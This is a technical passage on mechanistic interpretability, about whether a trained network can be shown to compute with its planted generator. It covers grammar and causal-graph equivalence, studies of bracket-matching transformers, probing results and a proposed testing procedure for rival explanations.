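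The control with false sums is probably the most widely applicable check. A researcher who has aligned a network with one algorithm can train the same kind of map on a second algorithm that the network could not plausibly be using. If both alignments succeed, the first is not evidence for its algorithm. Unlike a comparison with random networks, this control tests rival explanations of the same trained network. It can discredit an alignment but not confirm one, because even if the second algorithm fails to align, the first may also be false but easier to fit.

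### What a narrower map gives up

Narrowing the class further would exclude more parasite features. If researchers could swap only whole neurons, they could not join two directions diagonally. But they would also miss any variable that shares its neurons with others, as the two equalities did in the hierarchical-equality network. Even rotations miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* advises researchers to try more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as they then check whether the pathway they have found is parasitic.

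The choice of map affects how many explanations survive, but it does not establish that the survivors are true. Under a strict enough restriction, only one algorithm might align with a network, and in only one place. That explanation would be identifiable relative to the restriction, but *Parasite Features* points out that it could still be parasitic. A poor score under a narrow map is also ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or the map may be unable to find it. Both problems arise with the carry variable in Llama. Rotations did not find it, while a slightly wider map found it along with nine false variants, and neither result shows whether the model carries the one.

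## What the training data leave open about a planted grammar or causal graph

A planted generator adds a second source of uncertainty, because other generators could have produced the same training data. Those data do not favour a network that computes like one of these generators over one that computes like another.

### Different trees for the same strings

The simplest example is a grammar with one hidden symbol, S, and one visible symbol, a. It replaces S with aS with probability p, or with a alone with probability 1 − p. A second grammar uses Sa in place of aS and keeps the same probabilities. Both produce a string of n a's with probability

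P(n) = pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the string aaa has probability 0.125 under either grammar. But the first grammar builds it as (a (a (a))) and the second as (((a) a) a), so the trees are mirror images.

Two grammars are *weakly equivalent* if they generate the same strings and *strongly equivalent* if they also give those strings the same structures. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, defines an intermediate relation, *stochastic equivalence*, in which the grammars generate the same strings with the same probabilities. This is data-level equivalence for grammars. A network trained to predict the next symbol should make the same predictions under both grammars here (another a with probability p, the end of the string with probability 1 − p), so its training loss is not evidence for one over the other.

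The hidden symbols can differ too, as in an example that Horning uses to show how to convert grammars from one standard form to another:

| Grammar | How it builds baa |
|---|---|
| S → a or bSS | (b (a) (a)) |
| S → a or AB; A → b; B → SS | ((b) ((a) (a))) |
| S → a or bB; B → aS or bBS | (b (a (a))) |

With suitable probabilities, all three grammars are stochastically equivalent. In the first two, each a in baa is an S by itself, but in the third, the first a is only part of a B. A researcher who probed a network for an S at the first a would be looking for something that exists in only two of the grammars, and she could not determine from the strings which grammar produced them.

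### What more strings can settle

Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, asked what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. The learner makes a guess after each example, and it succeeds on a class of languages if, for every language in the class and every permitted order of examples, it eventually settles permanently on a correct guess. As Horning recounts, Gold proved that no learner can succeed on the finite-state languages from valid strings alone. If the learner also receives invalid strings, labelled as such, it can succeed even on the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class.

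Valid strings alone are not enough to identify a language that might be any finite set of the form a, aa, aaa and so on up to some length, or the infinite set with no limit. A teacher can show the learner a until it guesses that this is the only string, then add aa until it guesses that there are two, and continue with longer strings. If the learner makes the expected guess at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often while seeing every string in the infinite language, so it never identifies that language. If at some stage it never makes the expected guess, it fails to identify the finite language for that stage.

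Many cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must have an innate capacity for language, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows. The theorem is less relevant to planted generators, because its negative result depends on a teacher who can choose a misleading order, while a planted generator normally draws its strings at random. The positive result doesn't help identify trees, because Gold counted any description of the right language as correct. Even labelled invalid strings would therefore not separate the grammars in the table.

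Horning studied a learner that is given random strings. It has a list of candidate grammars, each with a prior probability, and chooses the one that maximizes the prior times the probability of the sample. He proved that as the sample grows, the chance of choosing anything but the "best" grammar approaches zero. But he defined the best grammar as the one with the highest prior among those stochastically equivalent to the true source.

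A quantity in his proof shows what the data contribute. For two grammars G and H, let

R = sum over all strings x of √(P(x | G) · P(x | H))

R is 1 if the grammars are stochastically equivalent and less than 1 otherwise. If the data come from G and the two priors are equal, the chance that a sample of k strings fails to favour G is at most Rᵏ. Suppose G is the first grammar above with p = 0.5, and H is the same grammar with p = 0.6. Then R is about 0.989, and after 1,000 strings the bound is about 0.00001. For G and its mirror image, R is 1, so the bound stays at 1. If the prior probability of one is 1.5 times that of the other, the posterior probability will be too, however many strings the learner sees.

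Horning remarks that it is generally "neither possible nor desirable" to require a learner to recover the exact grammar that produced the data. His theorem assumes that this grammar is among the candidates and that every candidate gives each string only one parse tree. Even under these favourable conditions, data can identify a grammar only up to stochastic equivalence.

### Trees and restricted families

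Observed trees can narrow the class further. If the training data included brackets, one string of two or more a's would distinguish the two mirror-image grammars. Brackets would not distinguish a grammar with two interchangeable copies of S from a grammar with one, because both produce the same trees. They would also change the experiment, since a network trained on bracketed strings can take the structure from its input instead of inferring it.

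Restricting the family of grammars also narrows the class. If a hidden symbol may appear only at the right-hand end of a rule, the rule S → Sa is excluded and only the first grammar remains. For a finite-state language, a researcher can ask for the deterministic automaton with the fewest states, which is unique apart from the names of the states. A restriction can also make it possible to learn from valid strings. For instance, if every candidate language is finite, the learner can always guess exactly the set of strings it has seen so far.

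But these restrictions come from the researcher. They can make her answer unique without giving any reason to think that the network's solution belongs to the same family.

### Causal graphs with the same independences

Causal graphs raise the same problem. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value, and Z copies Y in the same way with probability 0.8. The probability that all three are heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Now suppose instead that Z is the coin toss, Y copies Z with probability 0.8, and X copies Y with probability 0.9. The probability is again 0.36, and every other combination also has the same probability as before. Starting from Y gives the same result. In general,

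P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

All three graphs imply that X and Z are independent once Y is known, unlike a fourth graph in which X and Z both cause Y.

| Graph | Relation between X and Z | What changes if someone sets Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | independent given Y | Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | independent given Y | X |
| X ← Y → Z | independent given Y | X and Z |
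| X → Y ← Z | independent, but generally not given Y | neither |

Verma and Pearl (1990) show in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs without cycles can produce the same distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Researchers now call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. A chain of five variables belongs to a class of five graphs, one for each possible starting variable. If all five variables are linked to one another, the class has 120 graphs, one for each ordering.

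Some arrows point the same way in every graph in a class. Suppose X and Z both cause Y, and Y causes W. Reversing the arrow from Y to W would make the arrows from X and W meet at Y, which would imply that X and W are independent. X and W are dependent in the original graph, so observational data can establish that the arrow runs from Y to W.

More graphs fit the data if some variables may be hidden. If H is unobserved, the graph X ← H → Y → Z can produce any distribution that X → Y → Z can, as long as H can take enough values. In the four-variable example, a hidden common cause could replace the arrow from X to Y, but not the one from Y to W, because X and W would be independent if H caused both Y and W and there was no arrow between them. Verma and Pearl therefore distinguish a *genuine cause*, which is a cause in every model consistent with the data, from a merely potential one. Hidden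 variables can also impose constraints on the data that are not independences, so two graphs with the same independences can sometimes be distinguished.

More observations bring a researcher closer to the true distribution, but they cannot show which of the graphs that share it is correct. Even finding the right class of graphs requires assumptions, because two causal routes from X to Z might cancel exactly and make the variables look independent even though X affects Z. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that exact cancellation has probability zero under reasonable assumptions, though a near-cancellation can look the same in a finite sample. The number of samples needed to test an independence also grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. Ten binary variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and each combination needs enough cases. If Y always equals X, no observation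 can show which of them causes Z.

Interventional data are much more informative, as the last column of the table shows. Randomly setting Y and observing the other two variables would distinguish all four graphs. Setting X would show whether X causes Y or a hidden variable causes both. Knowing the order of events helps less, because it rules out arrows from later to earlier events but not hidden common causes.

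A researcher who wrote the generator can produce interventional data at any time, but those data narrow what the network could have learned only if the network trains on them. If she intervenes on the generator after training, the results reflect only the generator, which she already knew.

### From the data to one trained network

These results describe what an ideal learner could infer. A real network trains on a finite sample, and Horning has an example that shows how much can then depend on the prior. The sample has ten strings:

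b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa, aabb

Each string in the sample contains an even number of a's. The sample therefore fits a grammar that generates only such strings, but it also fits a simpler grammar that generates every string of a's and b's. By Horning's measure of complexity, the simpler grammar is 256 times as probable before the sample is considered. But it spreads its probability over more strings, so each step of a derivation has a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/3 under the even-number grammar. The sample takes 32 steps, which makes it (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the even-number grammar. That grammar therefore ends up about 39 times as probable as the simpler one (Horning, who rounds a logarithm, gives 44). If the sample took half as many steps, it would be only about 100 times as probable under the even-number grammar, and the simpler grammar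 would remain the more probable of the two.

A neural network's architecture, starting weights and optimiser together act as its prior. They influence which rule it learns when several fit the sample, as the hierarchical and linear rules do in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. Horning's prior is written down, but nobody has written down the network's preference, so researchers have to discover it by training networks. Training also usually stops before the fit is perfect, so a network's predictions may not exactly match those of any candidate generator.

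When the generators are equivalent, the preference also matters, and more data cannot correct it. Even a single generator allows different internal solutions, and researchers have studied this in detail for nested brackets.

### Nested brackets and attention

A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of one or more types. For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method of checking a string uses a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns in transformers that resembled this method, with the last position attending mainly to the most recent unclosed bracket.

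Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether such patterns are typical. They limited the depth of nesting and began with two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, the last position adds up a vector from every earlier bracket, weighted by attention. They proved that, under mild conditions, a network that predicts optimally at every length has to satisfy a *balance condition*, in which the contributions of two matched brackets cancel:

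(weight × vector of the opening bracket) + (weight × vector of the closing bracket) = 0

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the sum is (1, 0) when the last open bracket is round and (−1, 0) when it is square, and every matched pair adds (0, 0.1) instead of cancelling. After 1,000 pairs, the sums are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). The network then rescales each sum to length 1, giving roughly (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). As the number of pairs grows, the two rescaled sums become indistinguishable, so the network can no longer predict the correct closing bracket.

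Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. If an opening bracket receives three times as much attention as its partner, the partner's vector only has to be three times as long and point the opposite way. The ratio must be the same for every later bracket that attends to the pair, but the attention pattern need not resemble a stack and can even be uniform. After "[()", a network with uniform attention adds the vectors of all three brackets. The round brackets cancel, and the remaining square bracket's vector indicates that the next closing bracket must be square.

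In practice, a network trains on strings of limited length and doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Wen and colleagues proved that a near-optimal network must still approximately satisfy the balance condition, with the uncancelled part of each pair shrinking at least as fast as 1/N for strings of length N. Their proof that balance is also sufficient uses a six-layer block after attention, so some of the freedom in the attention comes from having a powerful component to process the sum. But they also trained networks with uniform attention that were more than 99 per cent accurate.

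### What the networks learned

They then trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. To measure how much the patterns varied, Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks of each kind from different random starts and calculated the average squared difference between their attention patterns on one string:

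| Second-layer attention patterns | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained networks without position information | 2.27 |
| Trained networks with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained networks whose first layer gives only type and depth | 0.24 |

The ordinary networks differed from one another almost as much as random patterns. Restricting the first layer reduced this variation by about 90%, so the architecture strongly affects how many different solutions training finds. Changing the learning rate or how the first layer represented type and depth still produced different patterns, most of them unlike a stack.

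Like He and colleagues' study of recurrent networks, this study compares different networks, not rival explanations of a single network. Networks with different attention patterns can still use the same algorithm. For example, two networks could both cancel the matched brackets and read off what remains, but with different attention weights and correspondingly different vectors. A researcher would have to examine the weights and vectors together to see this. This supports the paper's warning against *myopic* methods, which examine one component at a time.

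Wen and colleagues also proved that, for any two transformers of the same size, one can usually closely approximate both by setting weights to zero in two different ways in a single larger network with random weights. The two resulting networks can be identical in any one matrix chosen beforehand, so one cannot tell from that matrix alone which function a network computes. The theorem does not show that training produces such pairs, and Wen and colleagues say that their results do not conflict with research on whole circuits.

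The networks were much less successful on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Networks that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. The researchers then changed the training objective to penalize a network when inserting matched brackets at the start of a string changed its later predictions. This improved both the balance and the accuracy on long strings. The short strings did not determine how a network should treat long ones, and the penalty supplied some of the missing information.

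### Later work on attention and brackets

More recent studies suggest that attention can be a useful place to start. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) examines a small transformer that learned the zeta map, a one-to-one mapping between Dyck paths, whose upward and rightward steps pair off like opening and closing brackets. The network tended to attend first to the highest positions and then to neighbouring ones, while ignoring every upward step. This resembled the sweep map, a known procedure. The researchers also removed attention to the upward steps and used probes to confirm that the network computes the height at each position. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes attention as the most informative internal signal in this network.

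Their approach fits the advice in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), which treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers need to test by ablation or similar experiments.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts whole networks into short programs in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. For a one-layer transformer trained on brackets of one type nested at most two deep, the program had perfect task accuracy. This shows that a network can have a simple description even if its attention does not look like a stack. However, the task was easier than Wen and colleagues' because the network had to track only nesting depth, not which type of bracket to close.

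## Does the network contain its planted generator?

Researchers who plant a generator know exactly where a network's training data came from, but that alone doesn't tell them how the network computes. Those who treat it as knowledge of the network are assuming the containment claim, which is that the network computes using its generator's own variables and steps.

The claim that a network contains its planted generator is nearly always false if taken literally, because generating data and predicting it are different tasks. A grammar, for example, generates a string by expanding a root symbol. The network receives only the beginning of the string and has to predict the rest, so it has to infer hidden symbols from visible ones. A researcher therefore has to convert the generator into an algorithm that works in this direction, such as a parser, and test whether the network runs that algorithm.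 The conversion keeps the generator's variables but adds steps, and it can be done in many ways.

### Four possible outcomes

Two sets matter here. One contains the generators that fit the training data, including the planted one. The other contains the explanations that pass the researcher's tests on this particular network. Suppose she turns every generator she can think of from the first set into an explanation and tests them all. There are four possible results:

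| What passes | What she may claim | What else could produce this result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted generator | The network computes with its variables, as far as these tests and rivals can show | A rival she did not list would also pass |
| The planted generator and some rivals | The network computes with something they have in common | The tests are too weak, or the network has several routes to the answer |
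| Only a rival | The network probably learned a different solution | The search missed the planted generator |
| None | None of the listed explanations fits in the form she tested | The network stores the variables in a way that her maps cannot express |

A researcher hopes that only the planted generator will pass her tests on the network. Even if it does, the rivals also fit the data, so the support for the planted generator comes from those tests. How strong that support is depends on how many rivals she tried and how flexible her alignment maps were. If only a rival passes, training did not necessarily go wrong, since the network may predict perfectly using a different computation from the planted generator's.

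If the planted generator fails the test, the network may have learned a rival that the data did not rule out, or it may contain the planted generator in a form that the test cannot detect. A pass is also ambiguous, because training may have favoured the planted generator or the alignment map may be so flexible that every candidate would pass. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to vary one thing at a time. Running other tests on the same network shows how far the result depends on the test, and training other networks on the same data shows how tightly the data constrain what a network learns.

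### A tree that passes as a chain

A small example combines both uncertainties. The input is four random bits, and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One generator computes the label as a chain and another as a tree:

chain: s = x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3, then label = s ⊕ x4

tree: p = x1 ⊕ x2 and q = x3 ⊕ x4, then label = p ⊕ q

They give the same label on all 16 inputs, so no amount of training data can separate them.

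Suppose a network's only hidden layer holds just p and q, and its output is p ⊕ q. The tree fits perfectly, but the chain does not, because s is not a function of p and q. The inputs 0000 and 0011 both give p = q = 0, but s is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A swap from either input therefore has the same effect on the network, while the chain predicts opposite answers. Flipping x3 and x4 gives every input such a partner, so exactly half of all swaps match the chain's prediction under any alignment map, and the chain's IIA is 0.5. This is consistent with Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that no layer loses information about the input.

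Now add two neurons to the layer, one that copies x3 and one that copies x4, with no connections to the output. The network still computes p ⊕ q and behaves exactly as before. But there is now an invertible map that makes the chain fit:

(p, q, x3, x4) → (p ⊕ x3, x4, x3, q ⊕ x3 ⊕ x4)

The first new coordinate is s. The last is always 0 on ordinary inputs, because q equals x3 ⊕ x4. Take 1011 as the base and 0010 as the source:

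| | Layer (p, q, x3, x4) | New coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1011 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Source 0010 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Base with the source's s | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |

The chain also predicts 0, since the source's s and the base's x4 are both 1. Both inputs give 1 without the swap, so repeating either original output would have failed the test. Every other swap also succeeds. In the new coordinates, p ⊕ q equals the first coordinate ⊕ the second ⊕ the fourth. The fourth is 0, so the output is always the source's s ⊕ the base's x4, as the chain predicts. The IIA is therefore 1.00 over all 256 pairs.

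Looking for unusual activations would not expose the problem. The swap can change only p, leaving the base's q, x3 and x4 as they were, and both values of p occur with every combination of x3 and x4. For instance, the network has the state in the last row on inputs 0011 and 1111. Deleting the two copies is more revealing, because the network's answers and the tree's IIA of 1.00 don't change, but the chain's IIA falls back to 0.5. The chain's success therefore depends on values that the network never uses to produce its output, much like the inert gender neuron in *Parasite Features*. Here, though, both algorithms give the right label on every input, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

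### What a linear map would exclude

A researcher might try to exclude the chain by allowing only linear maps. Suppose the neurons hold 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 when p and q differ by more than a half. After a swap under a linear map, the difference between p and q is a weighted sum of the source's activations plus a weighted sum of the base's. If the base has x4 = 0, this difference must be close to zero for every source with s = 0 and far from zero for every source with s = 1. If the base has x4 = 1, the reverse must hold. Both requirements can hold only if the source's weighted sum is above some threshold for all inputs with one value of s and below it for all inputs with the other.

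No weighted sum of the layer state separates the inputs with s = 1 from those with s = 0. The inputs 1000 and 0010 have s = 1, and their layer states are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The inputs 0000 and 1010 have s = 0, and their states are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs of states add up to (1, 1, 1, 0), so any weighted sum has the same total for both pairs and cannot be higher for both members of one pair than for both members of the other. The linear map therefore cannot recover s, and the chain fails.

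This exclusion depends on how the network uses its activations. Suppose it instead outputs 1 when p + q is odd and 0 when it is even. On ordinary inputs nothing changes, but the linear map

(p, q, x3, x4) → (p + x3, q, x3, x4)

now gives the chain an IIA of 1.00. With 0000 as the base and 1010 as the source, for example, swapping the first coordinate sets p to 2. Since q is 0, the sum is even and the network outputs 0, as the chain predicts. A value of 2 never occurs on ordinary inputs, so a check for unusual activations would at least raise a question about this map.

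Allowing only linear maps gives the right answer for the original network, but we know this only because we specified the weights. A researcher who uses this restriction to rule out the chain in a trained network should therefore report her assumption about encoding with the result.

### Hidden symbols and dynamic programming

For grammars, Allen-Zhu and Li provide the most detailed evidence about containment. They test for a store of partial results and a way to combine them, both of which every dynamic program for parsing needs. Let DP(i, j, a) record whether the symbols at positions i + 1 to j could have come from the hidden symbol a. If a grammar rule replaces a with b followed by c, DP(k, j, a) is true whenever DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) are both true. A network that stores each result at the position where its stretch of symbols ends can apply this rule at position j after fetching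 DP(k, i, b) from position i.

The probes test whether the network stores the generator's hidden symbols. The main probe combined hidden states from the whole string, so it could use information from later positions that the network did not have when it processed the position in question. A stricter probe used only the hidden state at the end of a subtree, or that state and its immediate neighbours. It still recovered the hidden symbols whose subtrees ended there, where a dynamic program would need them.

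Allen-Zhu and Li used attention patterns to test for the combining step. After they subtracted the average attention for each distance between positions, the links between the ends of neighbouring subtrees remained, so closeness alone does not explain those links.

But one of their own comparisons shows that the two kinds of evidence can come apart. They also trained a network with fixed attention, in which each head averages over a set number of preceding symbols whatever those symbols are. This network cannot single out the ends of subtrees. On the hardest grammar, it nevertheless did better than the standard one:

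| | Standard network | Fixed-attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities | 0.00455 | 0.00112 |
| Probe accuracy, hidden level nearest the visible symbols | 100% | 100% |
| Next level up | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Next | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Next | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Level nearest the root | 85.9% | 93.5% |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the fixed-attention network has wider layers. Networks whose attention depends on both the symbols and their relative positions came even closer to the true probabilities (0.00043 for the best), so flexible attention probably helps. But the hidden symbols can be just as easy to recover from a network that cannot have the attention pattern, so recovering them is not evidence that a network combines partial results in this way.

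Allen-Zhu and Li did not test rival grammars, although some are easy to construct. A rule that replaces a with b c d can be split into two rules that replace a with b e and e with c d, or into two that replace a with f d and f with b c. If each split rule gets its own new symbol, the strings and their probabilities stay the same, but one grammar contains e and the other contains f. A probe might find both e and f, since the planted symbols and the boundaries between them nearly determine where e and f would go. Finding the planted grammar's symbols therefore doesn't show that the network implements that grammar rather than one of these two. Allen-Zhu and Li also chose layered grammars with a "canonical representation" to get clean results, and they do not claim that their findings extend to every context-free grammar.

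Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments did not swap hidden states either, so the evidence that the symbols are decodable is much stronger than the evidence that the network computes with them. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, whichever implementation the networks use, which is a suitably broad claim about a class of algorithms. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that carry out the bottom-up dynamic program Allen-Zhu and Li describe, for grammars of fixed depth. This proves that a transformer can run the algorithm, but not that training leads to it. Allen-Zhu and Li had already called the mere existence of such a network "not entirely satisfactory".

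### Beliefs about hidden states

A *hidden Markov model* is a generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. A simple one emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. An observer's *belief state* is the set of probabilities she gives to each of the three steps coming next. If she joins partway through, each probability is 1/3. Suppose she then sees a 0. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random bit, because the random bit is 0 only half the time. She now gives probability 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

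Two different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, she thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for later symbols differ.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on processes of this kind. They calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the network's activations. One process has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional final layer closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression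 on 20 per cent of the inputs and applied it to the other 80 per cent, but it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. It emerged gradually during training, which suggests it was not just a product of the architecture or the starting weights.

A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. No single layer represented these states well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). So the activations encode more than the next-symbol prediction.

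However, the comparison doesn't involve a rival generator. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one. Their regression could not distinguish between two minimal generators. The probability of any continuation is a weighted average over the hidden states, and so a linear function of the belief state. If no hidden state's continuation probabilities are a linear combination of the others', the belief state is also a linear function of the continuation probabilities. When two generators of the same process both meet this condition, each one's belief states are a linear function of the other's. A linear regression that recovers one set can therefore recover the other equally well.

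Any good predictor needs much of what the regression found. A near-optimal network has to distinguish histories that have different futures, because treating them alike would eventually make its predictions worse. The more surprising finding is that the network represents this information linearly, which good prediction doesn't require. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The network might therefore have contained the same information even if their regression had failed.

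An ideal observer updates its beliefs by multiplying each state's probability by the chance of emitting the new symbol and moving to each possible next state. It then adds up the results for each next state and rescales them to sum to 1. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the transformers do anything like this, so their results support a claim about what information can be decoded from the activations. To support a claim about computation, researchers would have to move the activations from one belief state to another and check that the later predictions change accordingly.

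### A causal graph in the attention weights

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, examined the computation itself. Their planted generator is a causal graph over the positions in a sequence, in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier one. Each sequence also has its own random table, which gives the probability of every symbol given the parent's symbol. The last symbol is random, and the network has to predict what would follow it according to the table. The network can learn the graph during training because the graph is the same for all sequences, but it has to estimate the table separately for each sequence.

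Suppose position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of position 4, and position 3 is the parent of position 5. The network receives the sequence A B C C B A. In the first layer, each position that has a parent attends to that parent and copies its symbol. In the second layer, the last position, which holds A, attends to the positions whose parent also holds A. These are positions 2 and 3, which hold B and C, so the network gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each. If it had learned a chain, in which each position's parent is the one before it, it would have predicted B.

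In Nichani and colleagues' experiments, the first layer's attention weights converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, which records each position's parent. They also proved that this happens in a simplified network where they trained only two matrices, one after the other. A position shares more information with its parent than with any other earlier position, so training strengthens the link to the parent fastest. They showed only by experiment that when positions have several parents, each attention head learns a different one.

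This is much better evidence about computation than a probe can give, because the weights specify every step in the simplified network. The network also predicts well with tables unlike those in training, as it should if it estimates the table from the sequence. It contains the graph, but uses it to count symbols and estimate the table, a step the generator doesn't perform because it draws symbols from a table it already has.

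Nichani and colleagues did not test rival graphs, and their design allows few of them. If all the variables are visible and their order is known, only one graph without redundant arrows normally fits the data. In this task, the positions supply the order, and a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The match therefore shows which positions are linked, but the network did not learn the direction of the arrows. A generator that produced the chain from right to left, using tables with the probabilities reversed and leaving the final symbol and its answer unchanged, could produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Training would then lead to the same network, and a researcher who read the arrows from its first layer would get every one backwards.

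### Mechanisms built into the weights

In each of these studies, the researchers knew the generator but had to infer the mechanism. Researchers can also choose the mechanism and build it into the network. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program, written in RASP, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether their interpretability methods recover the program.

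Compiled networks are not very realistic, because most of their weights and activations are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 networks that were more natural to implement known circuits, 85 of them based on compiled programs. During training, they made the same swap in the circuit and in the network, and penalised the network when the results differed.

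Such training is not enough, because it never swaps the components outside the circuit. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in one component. It could give the right answers, and respond correctly to swaps in that component, while other components still contributed to the result. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks this way, components outside the circuit affected the output. Their stricter method also swaps those components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap always had the right result on held-out inputs.

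Researchers come much closer to knowing the mechanism in these networks, so the networks are useful for comparing methods. ACDC had seemed about as good as subnetwork probing on circuits that people had identified by hand, but it was clearly better on the 16 networks (p ≈ 0.0004). The networks are very small, and each does only one task, so the ranking may not hold for large language models.

The known answer is also incomplete, because it specifies which attention heads and MLPs carry out each step but not how they do it internally. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

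Knowing a network's mechanism also does not guarantee that rival explanations will fail. The parity network with unread copies would pass both tests for the tree, since swapping p or q has the result that the tree predicts and swapping either copy changes nothing. But the chain also reaches an IIA of 1.00 under the non-linear map. We know that the network computes p and q and combines them because the tree was built into its weights, but the tree is still not the only algorithm that passes the tests.

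### How to test the containment claim

These cases suggest a procedure for researchers who want to test whether a network contains its planted generator:

1. *List the rivals before testing.* The list should include generators that produce the same data, such as grammars with different hidden symbols or graphs with reversed arrows. It should also include generators that fit only the training sample, which researchers can often rule out by checking the network's answers on new inputs. For each generator, the list should include more than one algorithm if possible.

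2. *Search equally hard for each one.* Every candidate should get the same class of alignment maps, the same layers, as many training swaps and as many random starts. Otherwise the planted generator may win simply because the researchers spent more time on it. Each explanation should then face the same held-out swaps, including those that should leave the answer unchanged.

3. *Add controls that lack the mechanism.* Randomly initialised networks show how much the map can achieve by itself. Networks with a rival mechanism built in are a stricter control, because they do the task correctly. If the planted generator passes on these networks too, passing on the trained network is weak evidence for containment. Such controls are practical, since Sun and Toneva used the technique from InterpBench to make the variants of their hand-written algorithms.

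4. *Check that the test can succeed.* The researchers should also build the planted mechanism into a network of the same size. If the test doesn't find it there, failure on the trained network means little. If the test does find it, failure on the trained network makes it more likely that training led to another solution, although the trained network might still encode the variables differently.

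5. *Train several networks on the same data.* If the planted generator passes on some of them and only a rival passes on others, and the controls behave as they should, the data probably left the choice open.

6. *Report every explanation that survives.* For each one that failed, the report should state which test or assumption excluded it.

For the parity network with unread copies, the last step would produce a table like this:

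| Test | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear maps allowed | passes | passes |
| Only linear maps allowed, with output 1 when p and q differ by more than a half | passes | fails |
| Non-linear maps allowed, unread copies deleted | passes | fails |

If the planted generator was the tree, these results support the containment claim, provided the researchers explain why they discount the chain's success in the first row. If it was the chain, the results count against the claim, even though researchers who ran only the first test, and only on the chain, would have reported a perfect score.
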